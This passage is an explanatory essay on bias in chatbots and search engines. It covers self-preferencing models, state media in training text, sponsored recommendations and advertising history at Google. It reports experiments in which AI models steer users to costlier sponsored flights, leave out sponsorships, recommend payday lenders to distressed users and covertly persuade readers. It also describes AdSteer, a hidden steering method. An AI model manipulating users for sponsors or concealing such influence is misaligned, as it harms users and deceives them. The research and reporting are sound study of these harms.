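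Word associations don't show whether a model would give bad advice, so Lehr and colleagues also asked models to rate options in realistic decisions. In one, a software firm was considering a security product that ran on either GPT or Gemini. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it rated the GPT version 5.74 out of 7 and the Gemini version 5.62. When told that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. The models favoured the side that matched their supposed identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered job candidates and a medical chatbot. Instructing them to be neutral hardly reduced this bias.

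These differences are statistically clear but small, mostly under a quarter of a point, so a real difference in quality or price could easily outweigh them. Even when correctly told that it was Gemini, Gemini rated a medical chatbot that ran on Claude as safer than one that ran on Gemini. The preference matters most when the options are otherwise about equal, as leading AI products often are.

In *LLMs Play Favorites*, Pinkowish tested that situation with newer models. Each model acted as a purchasing assistant for a fictional company that was choosing an AI supplier, and received proposals from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. The proposals differed only in the supplier's name, and their order rotated. Over more than 5,000 trials, telling a model who had made it changed which supplier it recommended, even when the information was false. Both OpenAI models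 in the test also chose OpenAI unusually often when the prompt didn't say who had made them.

The order of the proposals also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first one 33% of the time, the last 37%, and one of the two in the middle 30%. A company that used such an assistant to choose between similar suppliers might be hurt more by the order of the proposals than by the assistant's bias toward its maker, but it could fix the order problem by shuffling them.

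### Promotion and side effects

None of these experiments shows that a developer trained a model to promote its products. Lehr and colleagues' results suggest that much of the preference is a side effect. OpenAI would have no reason to build a model that praises Google when told it is Gemini. More likely, the model learned from human writing that people speak well of themselves and their own groups. A developer then triggers this habit simply by telling the chatbot its name.

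Pinkowish's result for OpenAI's models needs another explanation, because the prompt did not identify their maker. The preference must have come from training, but not necessarily from a decision to promote OpenAI. Its products might simply appear more often, or more favourably, in the training text. Researchers could check this by testing whether other companies' models favour OpenAI just as strongly when given no information about their maker. If they do, the training text is the likelier cause.

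Older research shows that models can favour companies with no connection to them. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found that models that write software prefer certain companies' services. In *LLM Whisperer* (2024), Meta's Llama models recommended Google's language models at least 7.8% of the time, while a Google model recommended them 2.6% of the time. Models from Google and OpenAI were also more likely than Llama to recommend Meta's virtual-reality headsets. Those models are long out of date, but the results make it harder to argue that models inevitably promote their owners' products.

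Intended promotion might instead appear as an instruction in the system prompt, like the pharmacy chain's order to mention its own painkillers first, or as a preference that stays with the company whatever name the model is given. The cause makes little difference to a user choosing between products, since the recommendation is biased either way, but it matters more for the remedy. A developer that finds a side effect can try to train it away, though a company that profits from the bias has less reason to look for it. A business that uses a model to choose suppliers can leave the maker's name out of the prompt.

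### Government rules and favoured countries

Governments can influence answers without owning the company, as China does with its rules on "core socialist values". In the United States, Trump's order on federal purchases calls for chatbots to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. A company can ignore that order if it accepts losing the government as a customer, whereas a Chinese company can't opt out of China's rules in the same way.

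*Do language models favor their home countries?*, a study in Harvard's Misinformation Review, tested whether models favor the country where their makers are based. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, Grok, the French model Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

All four models rated France's Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Ukraine's Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Trump and Russia's Vladimir Putin negatively, rather than simply favouring their own countries' leaders. Mistral, the French model, rated Macron no higher than the others did. Grok rated Zelenskyy highly, although Musk had criticised him. DeepSeek rated China's Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, but it consistently rated Macron higher than Xi, and among countries it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. This is probably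 because DeepSeek learned from a great deal of English text. When the researchers asked in Chinese, its ratings of Xi and China rose.

GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek agreed more often with flattering falsehoods about leaders they rated highly. They were less consistent about falsehoods that attacked a leader, and DeepSeek's filters blocked such claims about both Xi and Macron. Rules against abuse may therefore block propaganda that insults an opponent but not propaganda that praises the government behind it.

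The same study found signs of censorship in DeepSeek's reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. When DeepSeek rated Xi, its reasoning routinely mentioned the need to avoid "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and its answer then left them out. This is good evidence that the developer trained the model to avoid these subjects, though it doesn't show whether an official demanded it or the company was being cautious. Chinese chatbots have refused questions on the same subjects since 2023.

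A refusal at least tells the user that something is missing. DeepSeek's polite rating of Xi does not, unless the user reads the reasoning.

### State media in the training text

A government can also influence chatbots built by foreign companies. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how this could happen in China, then looked for the same pattern elsewhere (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, July 2026).

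CulturaX is a large public collection of web text that developers can use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. The second figure matters more because a model's answers about the Communist Party depend mostly on the training text about the Party. A government that controls the press can therefore influence answers on the subjects it cares about by dominating the text on those subjects alone.

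Commercial models had evidently learned from state media text. When given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, they completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary phrases from the web.

To test whether the text changes a model's opinions, the researchers trained Llama 2, an older model from Meta, further on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

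This experiment shows cause and effect, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect in a commercial model. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the state media last and in concentrated form, whereas developers normally mix such documents with billions of others and then apply post-training. The researchers therefore also asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons, against about 50% expected if language made no difference. The researchers found the same pattern with questions from real users.

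Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries where one language dominates. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with answers in English. In countries with a very free press, answers in the two languages differed little, and those in the local language were sometimes slightly more critical.

The comparison between countries is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and a model may have seen less text in their languages or learned different habits of politeness from it. Private citizens who fear punishment also write more kindly about their rulers, so some of the effect may come from self-censorship rather than state media. But the Chinese evidence makes it likely that press control affects the answers, since the researchers found the state's articles in the training text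 and phrases from them in commercial models, and changed a model's answers by adding more of the articles.

Political leaders who control the press built up the archives long before chatbots existed, so they did not need to plan any of this. They now have a reason to publish more. An American company with no censors and no Chinese owner can give a reader in Beijing a more favorable account of the Chinese government than it gives a reader in Boston, and neither reader would ordinarily see the other's answer.

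## What advertising does to a chatbot's recommendations

An advertiser that wants to influence a chatbot's answers can pay the company that runs it, whereas a government has to publish a great deal of text and hope that developers train on it. The payment's effect on an answer depends largely on whether the model that writes the answer is given information about the sponsor.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, the model writes its answer without information about advertisers, and a separate system then places a labelled advertisement beside it. Someone who asks for enchilada recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. Search engines have long shown advertisements in a similar way.

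A company can instead list its sponsors for the model and instruct it to favour them, for instance in the system prompt, as in the pharmacy chain example. The resulting sponsored recommendation may look exactly like honest advice.

The third design is a native advertisement, which is part of the answer's text and is written in the same voice. An answer about last-minute holidays might include a sentence praising one airline.

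OpenAI says ChatGPT uses the first design. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. Microsoft's Copilot was already using people's chat history to choose advertisements in 2024, according to *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Some companies refuse all advertising.

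It is harder to tell which companies use the other two designs, because they have little reason to announce it. In January 2026, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues wrote in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* that no company had yet put advertisements into the text of a model's answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that travel and shopping assistants, such as those of Expedia, Booking.com and Amazon, have a similar conflict of interest. These assistants recommend products on their owners' platforms, though this doesn't show that they favour the most profitable ones.

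### OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The company promised in *Тестирование рекламы в ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian version of its announcement, that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also said it would label advertisements, keep them visually separate from the answers, and show advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never the conversations.

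The advertisements go to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI said that during the test it would not show advertisements to users it believed were under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. A question about ibuprofen and lisinopril should therefore not bring up any advertisements.

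The rule about health leaves room for judgement. WeightWatchers, which sells weight-loss programmes, advertises on ChatGPT and paid 15.3% less per new customer there than through paid search, according to a measurement firm cited in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Its advertisements may appear only beside recipes and similar content, but people who ask for low-calorie recipes are often asking about their weight.

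OpenAI chooses advertisements by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past reactions to advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the system as it stood in October. A custom language model uses several turns of conversation to infer what the user wants, and advertisers then compete in an auction. This process is compatible with OpenAI's promise, because the system can choose advertisements based on the conversation without letting them affect the answer.

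ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, as The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports. The ads are available in 89 countries according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, or 83 according to The Information. But OpenAI had expected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026, which would have required roughly six times the August rate for the rest of the year. Being so far behind its target gives OpenAI a reason to try more effective kinds of advertisement.

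OpenAI's new advertisements with pictures appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, according to the company's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). A test announced in September is a bigger change. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which let users who click on an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by a business. ChatGPT's answer may stay independent, but users who click are then talking to a chatbot sponsored by a seller.

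The evidence that OpenAI has kept its main promise comes mostly from OpenAI. In March, it reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of users' trust, but those measures would not fall if answers changed in ways users didn't notice. OpenAI is also running pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two firms that check where advertisements appear. These pilots assess whether a conversation is suitable for an advertiser's brand, not whether ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers. An outsider could test for such favouritism by asking the same shopping questions before and after a company starts to advertise.

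### Models with instructions to favour sponsors

Wu and colleagues tested the second design on 23 models from seven families. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules of cooperative conversation, which are to be truthful, say as much as is needed, be relevant and be clear. From these they worked out seven situations in which favouring a sponsor would break at least one rule. They also drew on American law against deceptive advertising to show that some of this behaviour might be illegal.

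| Situation | How a model could favour the sponsor | What models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar flights, one of them sponsored and much dearer | Recommend the dearer one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to book an airline that isn't a sponsor | Bring up a sponsor's flight | Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time, GPT-5.1 in 88% of answers |
| The model describes both flights | Lie about them, or describe the sponsor's more warmly | No false facts; Grok 4.1 Fast was warmer about the sponsor in about 96% of answers, Claude Opus 4.5 in at most 4% |
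| The user might distrust a sponsored suggestion | Leave out the sponsorship | 65% of answers on average |
| The sponsor's flight has a drawback, its price | Leave out the price | 21% on average, mostly because of older models |
| The model can do the task itself, such as a maths problem | Send the user to a paid service | All models solved the problem; Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a service in 47% of answers, GPT-5.1 in none |
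| The sponsor would probably harm the user | Recommend it anyway | All models tested except Claude Opus 4.5 recommended payday lenders at least 60% of the time |

The rates for warmth, sponsorship and price count only answers that brought up the sponsor's flight.

In the main experiment, each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt named three randomly chosen airlines and asked the model to "prioritize" their flights. A customer asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model saw two similar flights, one from a sponsor for $1,200 to $1,500 and one from another airline for $500 to $699. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

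Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsor's flight 83% of the time, Qwen 3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. The sponsors were chosen at random, so bias toward particular airlines can't explain these rates. Two other wordings of the instruction gave similar results.

Models recommended the more expensive flight to richer customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6% of the time. The gap widened when models reasoned before answering, mainly because the rate for richer customers rose. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the largest gaps, although the paper gives its rate for poorer customers as 27% in one place and 0% in another. Claude Opus 4.5 treated the two groups almost the same.

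The customers differed in more than wealth, however. The richer ones were surgeons and lawyers who wanted to see friends or a concert, while the poorer ones had fast-food or warehouse jobs and were mostly flying because of an emergency. A model might have steered the poorer customers to the cheaper flight out of something like sympathy for their situation rather than because of their income.

### What one recommendation costs

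At the middle of each price range, the sponsor's flight costs $1,350 and the other costs $600, so a customer who follows the recommendation pays $750 more for a similar journey. With a 10% commission, the booking site gains $135, so the customer loses more than five dollars for every dollar the site earns. If all customers took the advice, they would overpay by an average of about $620 with Grok 4.1 Fast and $210 with Claude Opus 4.5.

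The same $750 hurts some people more than others. It is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. Wu and colleagues built this into an equation for how likely a model is to recommend the sponsor:

log-odds = α + β × (cheaper price − dearer price) / wealth + γ × commission

Here α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β is the weight of the customer's loss and γ is the weight of the company's gain in dollars. For the customer with $5,000, the middle term is −0.15β and the commission is $135. The researchers rescaled both terms to compare β with γ. Most models' recommendations varied with the customer's wealth, but fewer varied consistently with the commission.

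Maier and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated this part with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. With a 10% commission, it recommended the sponsor's flight to 10% of customers who had $500, 70% of those with $5,000 and 88% of those with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed these rates by at most seven percentage points. The model mostly followed the instruction to favour sponsors unless the customer seemed unable to pay, largely regardless of the commission.

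When customers could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the more expensive one about 21% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning switched on, recommended the more expensive flight to 93% of poorer customers who could afford neither.

### How far the flight experiment reaches

These models favoured sponsors because the researchers had asked them to. The experiment shows how readily models follow such a request, but it can't show whether ChatGPT favours advertisers, since OpenAI says ChatGPT's answers are independent of them. The newest models tested are also about a year old.

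One could also object that a model is doing its job when it follows the instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a business's instructions above a user's, and people expect an assistant in a shop to recommend what the shop wants to sell. Wu and colleagues reply that their wording was a suggestion, which left the choice to the model. This reply is not very convincing, because a new employee would probably take "please prioritize" as an order.

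The objection doesn't hold for payday lenders, which make small, short-term and very expensive loans. Under the system prompt in that test, the model was to promote the sponsors only when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Some users were short of rent, for example, and others had just gambled away their savings. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lenders, but GPT-5.1 did so 71% of the time, and it is hard to see how that followed its instructions.

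A business can use the system prompt to tell a chatbot to protect customers, and this worked to some degree for most models. But when the researchers told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both generally recommended the more expensive flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. This result is strange and should be replicated before anyone relies on it, but it suggests that businesses should test their instructions rather than assume they work.

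The 65% figure for hidden sponsorship also needs qualifying. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least willing to push a sponsor, but it left out the sponsorship in at least 95% of the answers that mentioned the sponsor's flight. Nobody had told the models to disclose it. A booking site could add a sponsorship label itself, which would be more reliable than leaving it to the model.

The measured rates also depend heavily on which model does the grading. Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same 1,000 replies from newer, openly available models. GPT-4o, the grader in the original study, marked 33% of the replies as hiding a sponsorship, while another model marked 5%. For the basic choice of flight, the share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 47% to 71%. The replication also found that models tend to favour sponsors, but the percentages are rough.

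### When the chatbot tries to persuade

The customers in Wu's study were imaginary, so it could not show whether people follow such advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, believing they would receive it. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored".

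One group used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of the page. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which showed them books in a swipeable row. In one of these groups, the sponsored books came first but had neutral descriptions. In the rest, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The table also gives the average detection score, which is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

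| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuaded and hid it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people chose at random, 20% would choose a sponsored book. Moving from search to a chatbot made no clear difference by itself, but persuasion nearly tripled the share who chose one. This is somewhat reassuring about advertisements that stay outside the chatbot's answer. It is worrying for sponsored agents, which talk to customers on a seller's behalf, although OpenAI may restrict what they can say.

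Even after reading a warning and with the word "Sponsored" in view, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without labels. That difference could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a slight rise. The comparison is also weaker than the others because the group with labels took part two weeks after the first experiment had ended. Readers can learn from a label that someone paid for a place in the list, but not that the chatbot is describing the other books less favourably.

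The models praised almost every sponsored book and matched it to the reader's tastes, while raising doubts about the other books or describing them flatly. Conversations with more of these doubts and flat descriptions were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, whereas extra praise made no measurable difference. These are correlations, since each model chose its own tactics. Outright false claims were rare, so a fact-checker would have found little wrong.

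The persuaded readers seem to have wanted their books. When the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, about a third in every group kept the book. Among the persuaded readers, that share was about five percentage points lower after they learned which books had sponsors. The sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse on average than the others, so the experiment measured how far a chatbot can steer people, not how much it can harm them. Participants also paid nothing for their books, and they might resist more when spending $1,350 of their own money on a flight.

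### Whether people notice

Tang and colleagues tested native advertisements using a chatbot that predicted each user's interests from the conversation, picked a relevant product at random and worked it into the answer. They randomly assigned 179 people to a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements.

Even with the label, 49% of people noticed no advertisements. Many saw that the chatbot had mentioned a product but didn't think of it as advertising. People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none. Those who used the labelled version found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Once people learned what the chatbot had been doing, they called it manipulative. A company that looked only at users' ratings would conclude that it should leave out the label.

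A larger study, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that honest labelling need not cost a company much. Participants compared answers that differed only in where the advertisement appeared. When it had no label, they preferred it late in the answer, where it blended in. When it had a label, they preferred it after the end of the answer, which is roughly where ChatGPT puts its advertisements, and said they would be most likely to click on it there too. But the researchers asked which advertisement people would click if they had to choose one, and their actual clicks may differ.

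### Making and detecting native advertisements

Researchers are working on smoother native advertisements. *AdSteer*, by Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), changes a model's word probabilities as the model writes. Once the model has begun a sponsor's brand name unprompted, *AdSteer* multiplies the odds of the next fragment of that name by e^*b*, where *b* is the strength of the push. If *b* is 2, a fragment's chance of being chosen rises from 20% to about 65%. The push fades as the name nears completion. The system prompt does not have to mention the sponsor, so people could not discover the arrangement by reading the prompt, which is how they discovered some of the changes to Grok.

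*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) proposes an auction meant to limit the damage advertising does to the answer. An advertisement qualifies only if a click is worth at least *f*/*q* to the advertiser, where *f* reflects the value of the material without advertising and *q* is the advertisement's relevance. If *f* is $0.60, a click must be worth $2 for an advertisement with a relevance of 0.3, and $6 for one with a relevance of 0.1. This makes irrelevant advertisements expensive, but a rich enough advertiser can still place one. The method also judges an answer's quality by how closely it resembles one without advertisements, so an answer that replaced a $600 flight with a similar one for $1,350 could score quite well.

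Software might catch native advertisements that people miss. Heineking and colleagues trained detectors on answers from AI search engines, some of which contained advertisements that language models had inserted. When newer models wrote subtler advertisements, the best detector still caught about 99% of them. A simple detector, of the kind that could easily run on a phone, caught 91% of advertisements like those in its training data but only 43% of the subtlest ones.

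The best detector also raised a false alarm on about 0.2% of answers without advertisements. Even at that very low rate, about two in three alarms would be false if only one answer in a thousand contained a native advertisement. All the advertisements in the test were artificial, and real advertisers may write better ones. Detectors of this kind also look for promotional text, so they would probably miss a plain sentence recommending the sponsor's flight.

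### Asking for a table

Users may be able to prevent that kind of recommendation themselves. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI, adding to the customer's message a request of up to 30 tokens to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's. With GPT-4o, the request worked much better than a system prompt to serve only the customer, which lowered the rate from 45% to 26%.

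The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests, because the request also told the model to choose the cheapest flight. That instruction alone cut the rate for the open models to 2.4%. A customer who cares about comfort or reliability can't as easily reduce the choice to one rule. The models also had only two flights to list. On a real website, the company decides which options the model sees, and a neutral table can't include a flight the company has left out.

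Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In their version of the payday-loan test, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. They counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, even if the reply was a warning. After checking 30 replies, they estimated the rate of such mistakes at below 2%, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate several times higher.

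They argue that comparing prices won't protect these users, because someone in financial distress can't shop around, so developers must train models not to recommend such loans. That is plausible, but they tried the table only on flights. A table of every way to cover the rent, with the full cost of each, might well show that the loan is the worst option, though the user would have to think to ask for one.

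## What advertising did to search engines

ChatGPT has carried advertisements for less than a year, too short a time to show how they will affect its answers. Google has sold advertisements beside its search results since 2000, and critics of commercial chatbots often cite it as a warning. The best evidence of harm concerns advertisers and rival companies, and the evidence that ordinary results got worse is weaker than many users believe.

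### What Google's founders expected

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, gave the best-known early warning. As doctoral students at Stanford, they described their prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

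Their example was a search for "cellular phone". One of the prototype's top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, which ranked high because of the links pointing to it. They wrote that a search engine that took money from phone companies would have difficulty justifying that result to those companies.

Brin and Page described several ways money could distort search results. OpenText, an early search engine, had reportedly sold companies the top places for particular searches, and it did not survive the uproar. A search engine could also slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and lower those of competitors, which outsiders would struggle to detect. It could even profit from bad results. Brin and Page had noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's home page when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive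 advertisement for that search, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary.

Even experts found it hard to evaluate search engines, so Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate bias if it was subtle. They wanted a competitive, transparent search engine in academia, but two years later Google began selling advertisements.

### Fainter labels and favoured services

Google sold labelled advertisements around its ordinary results, rather than places within them as OpenText had, and the labels became easier to miss. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, told search companies in 2002 to mark paid results clearly, and wrote to them again in 2013 because the markings had become less noticeable. Google later replaced the coloured background behind its advertisements with a small "Ad" label. In January 2020 it put website icons beside ordinary results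 on computers, where advertisements had that label, so the two looked much alike. It backed down on the icons after complaints.

The European Union's Google Shopping case comes closest to the hidden scoring that Brin and Page described. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for showing its own price-comparison service at or near the top of the results while its ranking rules pushed rivals down. Merchants pay for clicks in Google's service, so Google earned money from the favoured position. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page. The top result on the first page gets about 35% of clicks and the top result on the second page about 1%, so few shoppers would have seen the rivals. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024.

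Google argued that shoppers liked seeing products and prices immediately. In 2013 the FTC had closed its investigation of similar complaints because it thought the changes could plausibly have improved the results. Both authorities may have been right, since product pictures can save a shopper time today and still drive out a comparison site that would have found a lower price.

### The American monopoly case

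In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google handled about 90% of American searches in 2020 and almost 95% of those on phones. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to companies such as Apple, mainly to be the default search engine.

Mehta found that this position let Google charge advertisers more. The U.S. Department of Justice's slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote the finding that Google "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level".

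Google sells these advertisements by auction and can change prices by adjusting the auction's formula. In a simplified version, each advertiser's score is its bid multiplied by the chance that a user will click. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score. Suppose the winner bids $5 with a 10% chance of a click, and the runner-up bids $4 with a 5% chance. The scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so the winner pays 0.2/0.1, or $2. If Google counts the runner-up's chance as 7% instead, the runner-up's score rises to 0.28 and the winner pays $2.80. The price rises by 40%, although no bid has changed and the same advertiser wins. Google used an adjustment of this kind, called "squashing", and Mehta found that Google kept price increases small enough for advertisers to mistake them for the auction's normal ups and downs.

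Critics of Google more often cite an internal study from 2020, which indicated that Google would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. Mehta treated this as a sign of monopoly power, since a company with strong rivals would expect to lose customers. But the study doesn't show that Google actually made its results worse. In the same opinion, Mehta described Google as the industry's highest-quality search engine and credited its engineers for that.

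Mehta did find that the product Google sells to advertisers had become worse. Advertisers received less information about the searches that had triggered their advertisements and could no longer opt out of keyword matching, in which Google shows an advertisement for searches similar to the words the advertiser chose.

The remedies were milder than the government wanted. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google must also disclose material changes to its advertising auctions, so that it can't secretly adjust them to raise prices. But it may keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement. Mehta also refused to forbid Google from favouring its own services, the conduct at issue in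 the European case, because he saw no legal or factual basis for such a rule.

The judgment runs for six years, and Mehta said he would reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not substantially recover, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision on payments. Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

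### Whether the results got worse

Many people complain that Google's results are full of pages written to rank well and sell something. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tested this for product reviews. They wrote 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" and "best anvils", and collected the top 20 results for each from Google (through Startpage, which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They collected results first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

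The researchers looked especially for affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something there. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web contained such links, but most of the reviews that search engines ranked highly did. A simple research search engine that matched words in a large collection of web pages returned far fewer reviews with affiliate links. Higher-ranked pages also tended to have more affiliate links and to be longer, more repetitive and easier to read. These patterns hold on average across thousands of pages, but they hardly predict where any one page will rank.

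A review with affiliate links can still be good. Wirecutter, which belongs to The New York Times, earns money from such links and tests the products it recommends. But Bevendorff and colleagues also found large spam campaigns in all three search engines, including lists of products that nobody seemed to have tested. The researchers themselves had trouble telling honest pages from spam. When two of them independently sorted the leading websites into seven categories, they agreed only 76% of the time.

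Shops fund these pages, and the search engine may not have received any of that money. The problem is therefore different from the one Brin and Page predicted, and a search engine without advertisements would have it too. Bing had it despite its small market share, so Google's monopoly can't be the only cause. DuckDuckGo adds little evidence because its results were extremely similar to Bing's. Google's dominance may still have made the problem worse for all search engines, since its rivals also search the pages that people write to rank on Google.

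The news site 404 Media reported the research under a headline that overstates the evidence, *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. The study covered a single year, so it can't show a decline over a decade. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site, also pointed to a passage in which the researchers wrote that Google's results "seem to have improved to some extent" on affiliate spam. Each of Google's updates helped only temporarily, though, and the quality of the text fell in all three search engines.

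Google replied that the researchers had looked only at product reviews, a narrow part of what people search for, and had found its search engine doing better than its rivals. In 2024 it said a major update had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, a figure that Google measured itself and nobody outside the company can check.

Fighting spam can also expose a dominant company to investigation by regulators. The European Commission is investigating Google's policy against "parasite SEO", in which a seller publishes pages on a respected website to benefit from its high ranking. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* calls the investigation misguided and notes that a German court has already dismissed a similar claim. Website owners who earn money from such pages see the policy as a monopolist cutting off their income.

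### Doctorow's account of decline

The writer Cory Doctorow gave the most popular explanation of why online services get worse, a process he calls "enshittification". A company first treats its users well, often at a loss, until they find it hard to leave. It then makes the service worse for them to attract business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Once those customers also depend on the company, it takes as much as it can from both groups, leaving just enough value to keep them from quitting.

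Doctorow doesn't think this decline is inevitable. He argues that companies always have a motive to take more, but competitors, regulators, technical workarounds such as ad blockers, and employees who refuse to harm users can hold them back. Decline begins when these restraints fail. This makes the theory easier to test, because it predicts which companies should get worse and when.

Search fits the last stage best in its treatment of advertisers, who came to depend on Google, then paid more and received less information. Publishers can make a similar complaint, since Google's AI summaries use their work and Pew found that people click on fewer links when a summary appears. Judge Mehta declined to give publishers more say over how Google uses their content, because doing so was unrelated to the conduct he had found illegal.

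Ordinary users fit the account less well, because they could always leave Google by typing another address. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested why they stayed. Making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. But a third of those who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it afterwards. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. This suggests that habit and wrong beliefs about the alternatives kept people with Google at least as much as any real difficulty in leaving.

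Doctorow also points to emails from 2019 that came out in the monopoly case. Google's advertising side was worried about revenue and wanted more searches. Ben Gomes, then the head of search, objected that his team was getting more involved with advertising than was good for the product. The emails are good evidence of the pressure that Brin and Page had predicted, but they don't show that Google made its results worse in response, and the company denies that its advertising business affects how it ranks them.

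### Which conditions hold for chatbots

Google could raise prices and neglect quality with little consequence because it dominated the market, had paid to be the default search engine, and sold a service that people find hard to evaluate. Some of these conditions also apply to chatbots.

| Condition | Search | Chatbots in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant company | Yes | No |
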